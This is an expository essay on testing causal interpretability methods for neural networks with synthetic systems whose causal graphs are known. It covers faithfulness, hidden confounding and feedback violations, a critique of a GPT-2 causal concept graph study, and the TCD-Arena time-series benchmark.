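# Testing causal interpretability methods on synthetic systems with known causal graphs and deliberately broken assumptions

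## Causal graphs in neural networks and the three assumptions behind inferring them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, so nobody designs the resulting computation by hand. Interpretability researchers try to work out what that computation is. Much of their work addresses causal questions about which parts of a network affect which others and which parts produce a given behaviour.

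The methods that answer these questions rely on assumptions and can return a plausible but wrong causal graph. Such errors are hard to detect in a real trained network because its true graph is rarely known. One remedy is to test the method on a synthetic system whose causal graph the tester built, break the assumptions by a chosen amount, and count the method's mistakes.

### Activations, causal models and interventions

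An *activation* is the number or vector that one part of a network produces on a given input. The part can be a single unit (a "neuron"), a whole layer, or an attention head. Attention heads move information between word positions in a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated kinds of thing, which makes it awkward to study. Many researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate model that rewrites each activation vector as a few active "features" from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature stands for one concept.

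Talk of causes among activations needs a formal model. A *structural causal model* (SCM) is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. A very small one is

X = e1
Y = 3X + e2

where e1 and e2 are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, as all noise terms below will be. The equations run from right to left: X helps to set Y, and Y does nothing to X, even though algebra would let anyone rearrange the second line. An arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects gives the *causal graph*, here X→Y.

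An *intervention* replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Setting X to 1 is usually written do(X = 1). In the example, do(X = 1) moves the average of Y to 3, while do(Y = 3) leaves the average of X at 0. Observing that Y is 3 without intervening, however, raises the best linear guess for X to 0.9, because high values of Y tend to come with high values of X.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a trained network as a causal model of this kind, but without the noise. One variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first while holding everything else fixed can change the second. By that standard, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, engineers already have the complete causal graph of every network they train, including every weight. But nobody can read that graph, and researchers lack a small one over parts that people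 can understand, such as heads or SAE features.

### Recording activations and changing them

Some methods infer that graph only from recorded activations. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) runs a model on many inputs, stores the activations, and predicts each activation from those earlier in the network, using a linear regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. Each nonzero coefficient becomes an arrow in the graph. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) likewise learns an acyclic graph over SAE features. Both use *causal discovery*, a branch of statistics that developed in settings where experiments are costly or unethical.

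Other methods experiment on the network. In *activation patching*, a researcher might run a language model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and store the activation of one attention head. The researcher then runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", replaces that head's activation with the stored one, lets the later layers run as usual, and measures how far the prediction shifts from Paris towards Rome. A big shift means the head carries information the answer depends on. Circuit discovery repeats this test on many components and connections and keeps those with large effects. Together they form a *circuit*, the subset of the network that supposedly carries out the task.

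Some researchers work from recorded activations, even though a network allows any experiment, mostly because experiments take more compute. Patching needs roughly one intervention per candidate arrow, and two layers with SAE dictionaries of 32,768 features each, the size Yin and colleagues used, have over a billion candidate arrows between them. Gradient-based approximations reduce the compute, but they still need extra passes through the network.

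Recordings are weaker evidence than interventions. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) treats features picked out from naturally generated text as only candidates, and requires modifying the activation h, written do(h ← h + Δh), and checking the model's answers before making a causal claim. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) finds that features that look important by correlation are only partly causal, and that the most selective features are often not the ones with the largest effects.

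### From independence to arrows: the Markov condition and the PC algorithm

The *Markov condition* links the arrows in a causal graph to statistical independence in recordings. Under this condition, a variable is independent of everything not downstream of it once its direct causes are known. In a chain A→B→C or a common cause A←B→C, A and C are therefore independent once B is known. In a *collider*, A→B←C, A and C are independent but become dependent once B is known. For example, two dice are independent, but anyone who knows their sum and one of them can work out the other.

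Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, point out that the Markov condition costs nothing extra. Anyone who accepts that an SCM with independent noise describes the chosen variables gets it by construction. The real bets are elsewhere:

- *Causal faithfulness*: variables are independent only where the graph implies it, so every causal link leaves a statistical trace.
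- *No hidden confounding*, also called causal sufficiency: no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones.
- *Acyclicity*: no variable affects itself through a chain of arrows.

The classic PC algorithm relies on all three assumptions. It starts with a line between every pair of variables. It then tests each pair for independence, first unconditionally, then given one other variable, then two, and so on, and deletes the line as soon as a test finds independence. Next it looks for triples A–B–C in which A and C have no line between them. If B was not among the variables that made A and C independent, B must be a collider, so the algorithm draws A→B←C. A few further rules orient whatever lines they can without creating a new collider or a cycle. The rest stay undirected, because several graphs can imply the same independences. For example, PC cannot distinguish A→B→C from A←B←C,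 however much data it gets.

### Cancellation: a cause with no visible trace

Take three variables:

X = e0
M = 2X + e1
Y = −X + 0.5M + e2

The true graph has three arrows, X→M, M→Y and X→Y. X affects Y directly with strength −1 and through M with strength 2 × 0.5 = +1. These effects cancel out (*path cancellation*), so substituting M into the last line gives Y = 0.5e1 + e2, which doesn't contain X. X and Y are therefore independent, with Cov(X, Y) = 0, although X is a direct cause of Y.

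PC starts with lines between all three variables. Its first round of tests finds X and Y independent, so it deletes the line between them. It keeps the other two because X and M have a correlation of 0.89 and M and Y have a correlation of 0.2, which leaves X–M–Y. The test that separated X from Y did not condition on M, so PC marks M as a collider and returns X→M←Y. This graph omits the true arrow between X and Y and reverses one of the other two.

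More data will not help, because with Gaussian noise the wrong graph fits the data perfectly. If M = 2X + 0.4Y plus noise of variance 0.8, every variance and covariance matches. Interventions reveal the error. The wrong graph predicts that changing M leaves Y unchanged, but each unit increase in M raises Y by 0.5. It also predicts that changing Y changes M, but M stays the same. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives the general recipe for this counterexample, with two coefficients whose product is −1, and notes that the collider graph fits the resulting data.

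The broken assumption makes PC's output look more informative than it would without the cancellation. If every pair in the triangle stays dependent under every test, PC removes no lines, finds no colliders, and returns three undirected lines.

Two variables can have zero correlation and still be dependent, so a method that tests only for correlation can miss a causal link. In one example from Kugler and colleagues, X2 = X1 + N2 and X3 = 2X1 − X2 + N3, where X1, N2 and N3 are independent noise. The covariance of X2 and X3 is zero, but both contain X1 and N2, so they remain dependent if the noise is non-Gaussian. A test sensitive to more than correlation could in principle detect this link. No test could detect the link between X and Y in the X, M, Y system above, because Y contains no contribution from X.

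The standard defence of faithfulness is that the two routes have zero probability of cancelling exactly if the coefficients are drawn at random. But a network's weights come from training, which is hardly a random draw, and near-cancellation can cause the same error in a test on finite data.

Such triangles also arise naturally in a transformer. Each layer adds its output to the *residual stream*, a running total that retains earlier contributions. Information can therefore reach a late layer both directly and through an intermediate layer, and if the intermediate layer adds the negative of what it reads, the two routes cancel.

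Patching is not immune either. Setting X by hand and letting M respond moves Y by −1 + 1 = 0. Only an experiment that holds M fixed while changing X reveals the direct effect of −1. (Components that interact, or that take over for one another, raise further problems for patching.)

### Hidden confounding: dependence with no arrow

Now suppose that U is a variable nobody records:

X = U + e1
Y = U + e2

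U also has variance 1, so X and Y each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, which gives a correlation of 0.5. There is no arrow between X and Y, but PC, given only these two variables, finds them dependent and keeps the line. A regression of Y on X has a slope of 0.5, which could be mistaken for a causal effect. The true effect is zero, because do(X = 1) cuts X off from U and leaves Y unchanged. If the data included U, PC would find X and Y independent given U and remove the line.

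In a network, U is any component that the analysis leaves out. Suppose a researcher records one head in layer 5 and one in layer 7, and an unrecorded head in layer 2 feeds both. The activations of the two recorded heads will then be correlated whether or not one affects the other. Such unrecorded common causes are close to unavoidable. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that causal sufficiency holds only approximately in their setting, because the residual stream carries contributions from outside the modelled parts and an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Whatever the SAE misses goes unrecorded and can still influence later layers.

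The input is also a common cause. Activations are a deterministic function of the prompt, so all the variation in a recording comes from variation in the text. When a passage about cooking activates both a "food" feature and a "kitchen" feature, the passage acts as U. For the same reason, Yin and colleagues do not treat the error term in their regression as independent noise. It is the part of a nonlinear computation that a linear formula fails to capture. They claim only a sparse map of strong dependencies and do not appeal to the theorems that would justify calling it a causal graph, which seems appropriate for the method.

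### Feedback: the right link with the wrong strength

The last assumption fails when two variables drive each other:

X = 0.5Y + e1
Y = 0.5X + e2

Think of the noise terms as drawn once and then held while the loop settles. A push of size 1 on X raises Y by 0.5, which raises X by another 0.25, and so on, until X has risen by 1/(1 − 0.25) = 4/3. Solving the pair of equations gives

X = (4/3)(e1 + 0.5e2)
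Y = (4/3)(0.5e1 + e2)

so Var(X) = 20/9 and Cov(X, Y) = 16/9. The slope from regressing Y on X is therefore 16/20 = 0.8. The true effect is 0.5, as do(X = 1) would show, because fixing X stops the echo coming back from Y. A method that permits no cycles has to pick one direction, or leave the line undirected, and then credits a single arrow with influence that runs both ways.

Feedback between layers cannot happen within one forward pass of a transformer. Layer 7 can depend on layer 3, but layer 3 finishes before layer 7 starts. Yin and colleagues therefore fix the order of the layers in their method, so it doesn't have to learn the direction of the arrows from data. They call this constraint faithful to transformers, but warn that it would miss feedback within a layer in architectures that have it.

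Loops can still arise in two ways. A recurrent network feeds its own state back in at every step. A language model reads each word it generates, so a late layer at one word influences an early layer at the next. If the analysis keeps a separate variable for every layer at every word, the graph has no cycle, because influence only moves forward in time. If it averages each layer's activation over the whole generated passage, early and late layers affect each other, and the graph of these averages has a cycle. In larger networks, recordings that are too slow for the system raise a similar problem.

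### What goes into a synthetic generator

Each system above is a small synthetic generator. A full-sized generator is a program that produces thousands of such systems, each with its known causal graph, and it needs five parts.

A synthetic test system needs a graph, usually a random one with a chosen number of variables and arrows, and mechanisms, which are the equations along with their noise. It also needs a rule that sets which variables the method observes, how many samples it gets, how much measurement error they contain, and whether it may intervene. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses graphs of 10, 20 and 50 variables. The coefficients in its linear systems are drawn between 0.5 and 2 in size, with either sign, and each dataset has 2,000 observations.

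The fourth part is *violation strength*, a parameter that sets how far the system departs from an assumption. Each of the three examples has one. If M affects Y with strength b instead of 0.5, the covariance of X and Y is 2b − 1, which shrinks to zero as b approaches 0.5. If U enters both equations with weight c, the correlation between X and Y is c²/(c² + 1), which is 0 at c = 0, 0.2 at c = 0.5, and 0.5 at c = 1. If Y feeds back into X with strength c while X still affects Y with strength 0.5, the regression slope is (0.5 + c)/(1 + c²), which is the correct 0.5 at c = 0, 0.59 at c = 0.1, and 0.8 at c = 0.5.

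Large benchmarks take a similar approach. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (Montagna, Mastakouri et al., 2023) gives each pair of variables a 10% or 20% chance of sharing a hidden cause. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel et al., 2026) simulates an extra variable, varies how many of the others it influences, and then deletes it from the data. To test faithfulness, it moves the coefficients step by step towards full cancellation. Graded violations are more informative than a pass-or-fail test because hardly any real dataset meets every assumption exactly, so testers need to know how fast a method gets worse as the violations grow.

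The fifth part is a *score*. The commonest is the *structural Hamming distance* (SHD), the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to turn the inferred graph into the true one. *Precision* is the share of inferred arrows that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true arrows that the method found. Here is PC on the three examples, with an undirected line counted as correct wherever the true graph has an arrow it could stand for, as Yi and colleagues do:

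| System | True arrows | PC's output | SHD | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | X→M, M→Y, X→Y | X→M, Y→M | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Hidden confounder | none between X and Y | X–Y | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Feedback | X→Y, Y→X | X–Y | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Different errors can get the same score. PC gets an SHD of 1 on both the confounded system, where it reports a link that does not exist, and the feedback system, where the link it reports is real. The table does not show that a regression along the feedback link would overstate the effect by 60%. The scores also depend on how reversed arrows are counted. Montagna and colleagues count a reversed arrow as a missed one. If it does not also count as a false alarm, PC's precision on the cancellation example rises from 1/2 to 1.

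The choice of graphs can change which method performs better. Kugler and colleagues compared two algorithms on linear systems of 50 variables. DirectLiNGAM uses non-Gaussian noise to infer the direction of every arrow. FLOP searches for a well-fitting graph but cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences. On random graphs, FLOP had the lower SHD, even though the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. Random graphs contain many colliders, which determine the direction of most arrows. On chains with no colliders, 50 graphs fit equally well, so FLOP oriented the arrows at random and DirectLiNGAM did better. The design of the generator therefore partly determines the result, and Kugler and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should state such choices as openly as theorists state assumptions.

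### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Interpretability papers often use "faithfulness" to mean that an explanation matches what the network does, and seldom to mean the assumption that cancellation breaks. The usual test for a proposed circuit is to switch off everything outside it and measure how much of the full network's performance survives. Yin and colleagues report a score of this type, with 1 as the ideal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more strictly for attributions, which are scores for how much each part contributed to an output. The scores must predict the effects of interventions to within a set tolerance, and the interventions must put the model only into states that its training covered.

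*Causal faithfulness* is a property of data in relation to a graph, while *behavioural faithfulness* is a property of a proposed circuit in relation to a network. Neither guarantees the other. In the cancellation system, with X as the input and Y as the output, the average response of Y to X is zero. A circuit that leaves out both routes from X reproduces that average perfectly, so it is behaviourally faithful on that measure even though it misses every arrow that leaves X. Conversely, data can be causally faithful to a network's true graph even when a proposed circuit omits half the components the task needs.

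Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten interpretability papers and judged that five offered a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without separately stating the assumptions the causal claim needs. Three more did so in part. For activation patching, they list the assumptions that usually go unstated: that the patched components cover all the causal routes, that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the chosen measure of behaviour captures the property of interest.

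The audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole. One person coded the ten papers, which Lin and Liu had hand-picked, and a follow-up on 30 papers relied on titles and abstracts, where few people would look for a list of assumptions. Whatever the audit's count, a high behavioural score shows only that a circuit is enough to reproduce the measured outputs under the chosen interventions, and a graph with missing or reversed arrows can pass that test.

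## A causal graph inferred from GPT-2's activations with no known answer to check it

In March 2026, Meherab and colleagues inferred a causal graph from recorded activations of GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 language model with 24 layers. The nodes of this "Causal Concept Graph" are SAE features, and its arrows are meant to show how concepts influence one another as GPT-2 processes a reasoning question. Nobody knows the true graph, so Meherab and colleagues evaluate theirs with a score they devised. Their graph scores 5.65, and a random choice of features scores 1.03. Computing the score requires only the fitted graph and the recorded activations, not another run of GPT-2.

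### How the fit works

Meherab and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets: ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. For each question they averaged the layer 12 activation over all the words. An SAE rewrote this average as 256 features, keeping the 13 strongest and setting the rest to zero. They then selected the 64 features that were active most often. For each dataset this gives a table C with 300 rows (questions) and 64 columns (features), and they fitted a matrix of weights W that minimises

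‖C − CW‖² + λ1‖W‖₁ + λ2 h(W), where h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − 64

The first term is the squared error from predicting each feature as a weighted sum of the others. A nonzero entry W_ij represents an arrow from feature i to feature j, and the diagonal is fixed at zero so that no feature is used to predict itself. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by λ1 = 0.02, which pushes weak weights to zero.

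The third term penalises feedback loops. The matrix S = W∘W is W with every entry squared, so negative weights cannot cancel positive ones. Its exponential, e^S, is the sum I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + …. To get the diagonal of S², the squared weights are multiplied along each two-arrow route that returns to its starting point, and the products are added up. The diagonal of S³ does the same for three-arrow routes, and so on. The trace of e^S, which is the sum of its diagonal, equals 64 (the contribution of I) only if there are no loops. For two features with weight a in one direction and b in the other, h is roughly a²b², which is zero only if one of the arrows is missing.

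Meherab and colleagues attribute this penalty to a 2022 method called DAGMA, but *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. The penalty replaces a search through a vast number of graphs with a smooth minimisation that standard software can attempt. The problem remains hard (*Exploiting Non-Negativity in DAG Structure Learning*, 2026), and the software may settle on a graph that isn't the best one. Zheng and colleagues also cite proofs that minimising squared error can recover the true graph without assuming causal faithfulness. But those proofs concern data from an acyclic linear model of the measured variables, so they don't guarantee the true graph when there are hidden confounders.

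Zheng and colleagues increase the penalty on h until h falls below a tolerance, then delete weak arrows. Meherab and colleagues instead fix the penalty weight, λ2, at 0.05 and treat final values of h between 0.0005 and 0.0006 as zero. But a single loop between two variables, with a weight of 0.15 in each direction, would produce an h of 0.0005, and they count any weight above 0.01 as an arrow when they compute their score. The graphs may therefore still contain loops.

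The fitted graphs have 226 arrows for ARC-Challenge, 260 for StrategyQA and 234 for LogiQA, out of 4,032 possible. Meherab and colleagues describe the LogiQA graph as the most chain-like and connect this to the step-by-step deduction that LogiQA questions require. But their chart of prompt lengths shows that the LogiQA prompts have almost no words, because the dataset stores the context in separate fields. If GPT-2 received those prompts, the graph's chain-like shape can hardly reflect deduction.

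### A score computed inside the fitted model

The *Causal Fidelity Score* is supposed to show that the graph identifies influential features. To get the effect of feature i, Meherab and colleagues set its column in C to zero, recompute the predictions CW, and measure how much the predictions change for the features that i points to. Because the model is linear, this amounts to

effect of i = (average weight of the arrows leaving i) × (total activation of i over the 300 questions)

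Both factors are available as soon as the fit is finished. Unlike an ablation of the network, this calculation does not remove a feature from GPT-2's activations and rerun the later layers.

The score then pairs the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows with 20 random ones. It divides the effect of the first feature in each pair by the effect of the second (or by 0.001, if that is larger), caps the ratio at 10, and averages the ratios. Picking features by the graph scores 5.65, compared with 3.38 for picking them by how much their activation varies and 2.48 for picking them by the size of their activation. The comparison is biased towards the graph, because the graph supplies both the choice of features and the weights that define their effects.

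Many ratios reach the cap because random features often have no outgoing arrows, which makes their effect zero. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that 5.65 is a lower bound, but that doesn't follow. They suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows, which could easily lower the score by removing the near-zero denominators.

The random baseline is also puzzling. If 30% of features had no outgoing arrows and the rest had equal effects, comparing random features with other random features would give an average of about 2.6. Meherab and colleagues report 1.032 ± 0.034, with identical figures for all three datasets even though their graphs differ. They say only that the baseline is near 1 by construction.

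They also use the same 300 questions to train the SAE, fit the graph and compute the score. Each question has 13 active features, so C has at most 3,900 nonzero activations, and each of the 64 features is active on at most 61 questions on average. That is little data for choosing among 4,032 possible arrows, and some of the chosen arrows could be due to chance. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, comes from 15 runs, with five random seeds on each of the three datasets. Changing the seed doesn't test whether the graph would hold up on new questions.

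### Features in the same layer cannot cause one another

A more basic problem is that, because of how a transformer works, none of the arrows can be a causal link inside GPT-2. Neither this objection nor the controls below come from Meherab and colleagues.

All 64 features come from layer 12, which takes input only from earlier layers. Its attention heads use layer 11's output at other words, so GPT-2 has no path from one layer 12 feature to another, even across words. Any statistical dependence between two of these features must come from the prompt and the earlier layers, or from the SAE, which allows only 13 active features, so one active feature can keep another inactive.

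Suppose a component U in layer 5 feeds two features in layer 12:

A = U + e1
B = U + e2

This is the confounded pair from the introduction under new names, with variances of 2, a covariance of 1 and no arrow between A and B. Here is what the fit does with them if U is not in the table, taking the squared error as an average per question:

| Fitted arrows | Squared error | Error plus λ1 term |
|---|---|---|
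| none (the truth) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| A→B, weight 0.495 | 3.50 | 3.51 |
| B→A, weight 0.495 | 3.50 | 3.51 |

The fit rejects the correct graph because A helps predict B. Removing the arrow would take a λ1 of at least 2, a hundred times the actual setting. The two directions tie exactly, so the choice between them depends on accidents such as the starting values. (If A and B had different variances, one direction would have a lower squared error, but only because of the scale of the activations.) With λ2 at 0.05, keeping both arrows gives an even lower total of 3.02, including the loop penalty. The printed formula sums the error over 300 questions, which makes the penalties even weaker by comparison.

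The method can draw an arrow between two unrelated features, because the model as printed has no constant term and SAE activations are never negative. Suppose two independent features each equal 1 on 20% of questions and 0 otherwise. The best weight for predicting one from the other is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, or 0.15 after the λ1 term shrinks it. Subtracting each feature's average beforehand would fix this, but Meherab and colleagues do not mention doing so.

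Suppose we compute the Causal Fidelity Score for A and B, using a graph that forbids loops and has its arrow pointing from A to B. A is the chosen feature because it has the most outgoing arrows. The ratio hits the cap of 10 if the random feature is B, whose effect is zero, and is 1 if the random feature is A. The average is 5.5, almost the same as the published 5.65. The closeness is a coincidence, but the example shows that a system with no causal links between its features can achieve such a score.

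The same control suggests another explanation for one of the paper's main ablation results. Without the acyclicity penalty, the score falls from 5.65 to 4.2, which Meherab and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. In the control, removing the penalty gives A and B equal arrows in both directions, so their effects match and the score drops from 5.5 to 1. The penalty had no causal order to recover there, and raised the score only by leaving one feature without outgoing arrows.

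Intervening on GPT-2 would show whether any given arrow in the graph is causal. Removing A from the layer 12 activation may change later layers and the answer, but it cannot change what the earlier layers contributed to B. Running the SAE again on the edited activation might change the measured value of B if the two features overlap, but that change would come from the SAE, not GPT-2. The graphs may still be useful for showing which concepts tend to occur together.

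Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that their model is linear although transformers are not, that they tested only GPT-2 Medium, and that they compared their method with simplified versions of rival methods. They describe the graphs as partial evidence about GPT-2. They also note that reasoning probably spans several layers and suggest building graphs that do too. Such graphs could at least have real arrows, as the multi-layer graphs of Yin and colleagues do.

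### Adding the order of words

Song, Sun and colleagues, in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025), had a known answer for part of their work. They model the activation x at word t as a linear mixture of hidden concepts z, which depend on earlier concepts and on one another:

x_t = A z_t
z_t = B1 z_(t−1) + B2 z_(t−2) + … + M z_t + e_t

The B matrices hold arrows from earlier words, and M holds arrows between concepts at the same word, which must not form loops. The method learns the concepts and the arrows together by minimising the error in reconstructing x, while keeping the arrows few and the noise terms independent.

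Song and colleagues generated data from this model with three concepts and known matrices, and the method recovered both the concepts and the arrows. They then scaled up to 1,024 dimensions and 50 million samples. The recovered concepts had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones, but they don't report how many arrows were missing or false at that scale.

A successful synthetic test can reveal little about the theory behind a method. The earlier version of the paper justified the method with an existing theorem about when concepts can be recovered uniquely. The synthetic test had succeeded even though, as Song and colleagues explain in the conference version, a linear model cannot satisfy one of that theorem's assumptions. The conference version proves a new result.

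The new theorem's requirements include independent, mostly non-Gaussian noise and at least as many activation dimensions as concepts. It also needs restrictions on the arrows, such as a particular kind of sparsity in M, to separate individual concepts. Song and colleagues say they built the synthetic data to meet the conditions, so their tests do not show what happens when, for example, a hidden confounder makes the noise terms dependent.

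Real activations are unlikely to meet this condition. The main examples come from Pythia-160M, a small open language model whose activations have 768 dimensions, but the method learned 3,072 concepts from them. The earlier version cites work on sparse dictionaries to argue that sparse concepts can still be recovered when they outnumber the dimensions. That may be right, but it is a further assumption that the new theorem does not cover.

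For a check closer to real data, Song and colleagues chose texts with an obvious pattern, such as court documents that begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED". They scored each pattern by dividing the weight of the matching arrow by the standard deviation of all the weights. The score was 19.95 for legal text, against 0.54 for a standard SAE followed by a regression. It was 8.63 against 0.94 for XML files and 2.66 against 0.74 for emails. The method evidently picks out these patterns much better than the baseline. But the known answer here is a regularity in the documents, and the test does not show that one concept causes the other inside Pythia.

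The same-layer objection applies here as well. M connects concepts within one layer at one word, so its arrows cannot be effects inside the network. The objection also applies to the delayed arrows, because when the text is fixed in advance, a layer's activation at "AFFIRMED" depends on lower layers at "APPEALS" and never on the same layer there. A later word cannot influence an earlier one, so a delayed arrow cannot have its direction reversed, but the concepts it connects could still have a shared cause.

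Song and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may miss nonlinear interactions, that their form of time dependence may miss long-range links, and that how GPT-2 splits text into tokens strongly affects the results.

### Graphs built from rewritten text

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) works with text rather than activations. Its method prompts a language model to classify texts, name the concepts that distinguish the classes, and label each text with those concepts. The model then rewrites a text so that one concept changes and the rest stay the same. For a patient who reports "a strong headache that gets worse in the light", the rewrite might drop the sensitivity to light. Each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for another, which produces a chain of counterfactual texts. A causal discovery algorithm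 that permits loops then infers a graph from the concept labels and the predicted classes.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues state that no ground-truth graph exists for this process. One of their datasets, about diagnosing diseases, comes from a known causal graph, and the models name concepts that match its variables. But that graph describes how the patients' texts came about. The three language models they tested have different graphs, and the known graph can't be used to determine which of them is right.

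They therefore check whether each concept's inferred causes predict it better than other sets of concepts do. For one model, gpt-oss-20b, the inferred causes of the diagnosis predict it with 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 59% for sets that leave out at least one of them. The inferred causes predict better than that average for every model and dataset. This is good evidence that the graphs capture real dependencies but weak evidence about their direction, because effects also predict their causes. In the control above, A predicts B exactly as well as B predicts A. They also find that the graph stops changing as they add rewrites, but a wrong graph can be just as stable.

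Another problem is that the rewriting step can discard evidence of real causal effects. The method rejects a rewrite if more than one or two other concepts change along with the target, which removes bad edits when the extra changes are mistakes. But if a concept does drive three others, changing it should change all three, and the filter would reject that rewrite.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues note that their test checks only direct causes, not longer chains. They also warn that the concepts may depend on how they batch the texts, and that because the model labels and judges its own rewrites, its mistakes can spread.

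### Matching the claim to the evidence

All three methods need a way to determine which claims their evidence supports. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether A varies with B. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether changing A changes B. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether B would have been different for this particular input if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

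By this standard, the Causal Fidelity Score is on the lowest rung, since it is calculated only from weights that Meherab and colleagues fitted to recordings. Yet they present the effects behind it as "direct evidence that the graph identifies high-causal-reach nodes", which is a claim about interventions. Joshi and colleagues warn about inferring causation from correlation in this way.

They add that evidence must also be *identifying*, meaning that it rules out the other explanations. The recordings of A and B fit three graphs equally well: A→B, B→A, and a shared cause with no arrow between them. Theorems like the one Song and colleagues prove can narrow down the possible concepts and arrows if their assumptions hold. But recovering a feature uniquely does not establish that the model computes with it, as Joshi and colleagues point out about a related method, so an intervention is still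 needed.

To see how common the mismatch is, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They judged that 53.5% used language stronger than the evidence supported, or 47% if they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These figures are rough because language models classified the claims with only moderate agreement and the papers were not selected systematically. Joshi and colleagues stress that the count measures wording and does not show that the underlying findings are wrong.

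## Simulated time series with adjustable violations

A simulator can supply a true graph to compare with the inferred one, which the GPT-2 graphs lacked. TCD-Arena, a testing kit that Stein and colleagues released in 2026, simulates time series, which are variables recorded step by step. Stein and colleagues used its data to test ten causal discovery algorithms under 33 kinds of violations of assumptions, each at five strengths. The tests took more than 30 million runs.

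### The generating equation and its three graphs

Every series follows the same equation:

X_i(t) = Σ_d Σ_l A(i,d,l) · f(X_d(t − l)) + e_i(t)

X_i(t) is the value of series i at step t. The sums run over every series d and every lag l, from 0 (the same step) up to a maximum L. The coefficient A(i,d,l) sets how strongly series d affects series i after l steps, and the true graph has an arrow wherever this coefficient isn't zero. The function f leaves its input unchanged except in tests of nonlinearity, and e_i(t) is independent noise with variance 1. Here is a small example:

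X1(t) = 0.4 X2(t − 1) + e1(t)
X2(t) = 0.4 X1(t − 2) + 0.3 X1(t) + e2(t)

Stein and colleagues score each algorithm on up to three graphs:

- The *window graph* contains each delayed arrow along with its lag. In the example, X2 affects X1 after one step and X1 affects X2 after two.
- The *summary graph* keeps the delayed arrows but drops the lags, which leaves X2→X1 and X1→X2.
- The *instantaneous graph* contains only same-step arrows, here X1→X2.

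An effect can't come before its cause, so an arrow between two time steps must point from the earlier step to the later one. Arrows within a single time step are as hard to orient as arrows in data with no time order, and four of the ten algorithms don't infer them.

The simulated systems are small, with either five series and lags of up to three steps or seven series and lags of up to four. They run for 250 or 1,000 steps. Nonzero coefficients can be positive or negative, with absolute values between 0.3 and 0.5.

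The score is the SHD divided by the number of true arrows, so a perfect graph scores 0 and an empty graph scores 1. The algorithms rate every possible arrow, and Stein and colleagues apply the cut-off that gives the lowest SHD. Finding that cut-off requires knowing the true graph, so a user with real data should expect more errors than in these tests.

### Adding hidden causes and cancelling effects

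TCD-Arena simulates hidden confounding in two ways. One adds outside variables whose values are fresh noise at every time step. These variables can affect several series at once, and no series affects them. Raising the probability that an outside variable affects any given series makes it more likely that two series share a hidden cause.

The other procedure simulates one extra series that can send and receive delayed effects, then deletes it from the data. Violation strength is the probability of a link to or from this series. Stein and colleagues list link probabilities from 0.135 to 0.7 for both procedures, but their detailed descriptions give 0.2 to 1 for the outside variables and 0.1 to 0.9 for the deleted series, so the code is worth checking before repeating the test. Links from the hidden variables have coefficients of 0.8 to 0.9, about twice the usual size, so the confounding is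 strong.

Deleting a series can hide an intermediate cause as well as a common cause. If X1 affects the deleted series and the deleted series affects X2, then X1 still affects X2 indirectly. If the scorer drops the deleted series from the true graph without adding X1→X2, an algorithm that draws that edge loses points for finding a real effect.

For unfaithfulness, the program builds the triangle from the introduction with an adjustable remainder d. It draws v between 0.3 and 0.5 and sets

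X_k = 2v·X_j + e_k
X_i = (−v + d)·X_j + 0.5·X_k + e_i

The path through X_k contributes 2v × 0.5 = v and the direct path contributes −v + d, so the total effect of X_j on X_i is d. Across the five levels, d falls from 0.2 to 0 in steps of 0.05. In a delayed version, X_j affects X_i directly after two steps, and X_k affects it after one.

If these three variables were the whole system, X_j and X_i would have a correlation of about 0.18 at d = 0.2, 0.09 at d = 0.1 and 0.04 at d = 0.05. A standard 5% test needs a correlation of about 0.12 with 250 independent samples and 0.06 with 1,000. At d = 0.1, the test would therefore usually find the link with 1,000 samples and usually miss it with 250. (*Strong faithfulness*, a stricter assumption, rules out such near-cancellations.)

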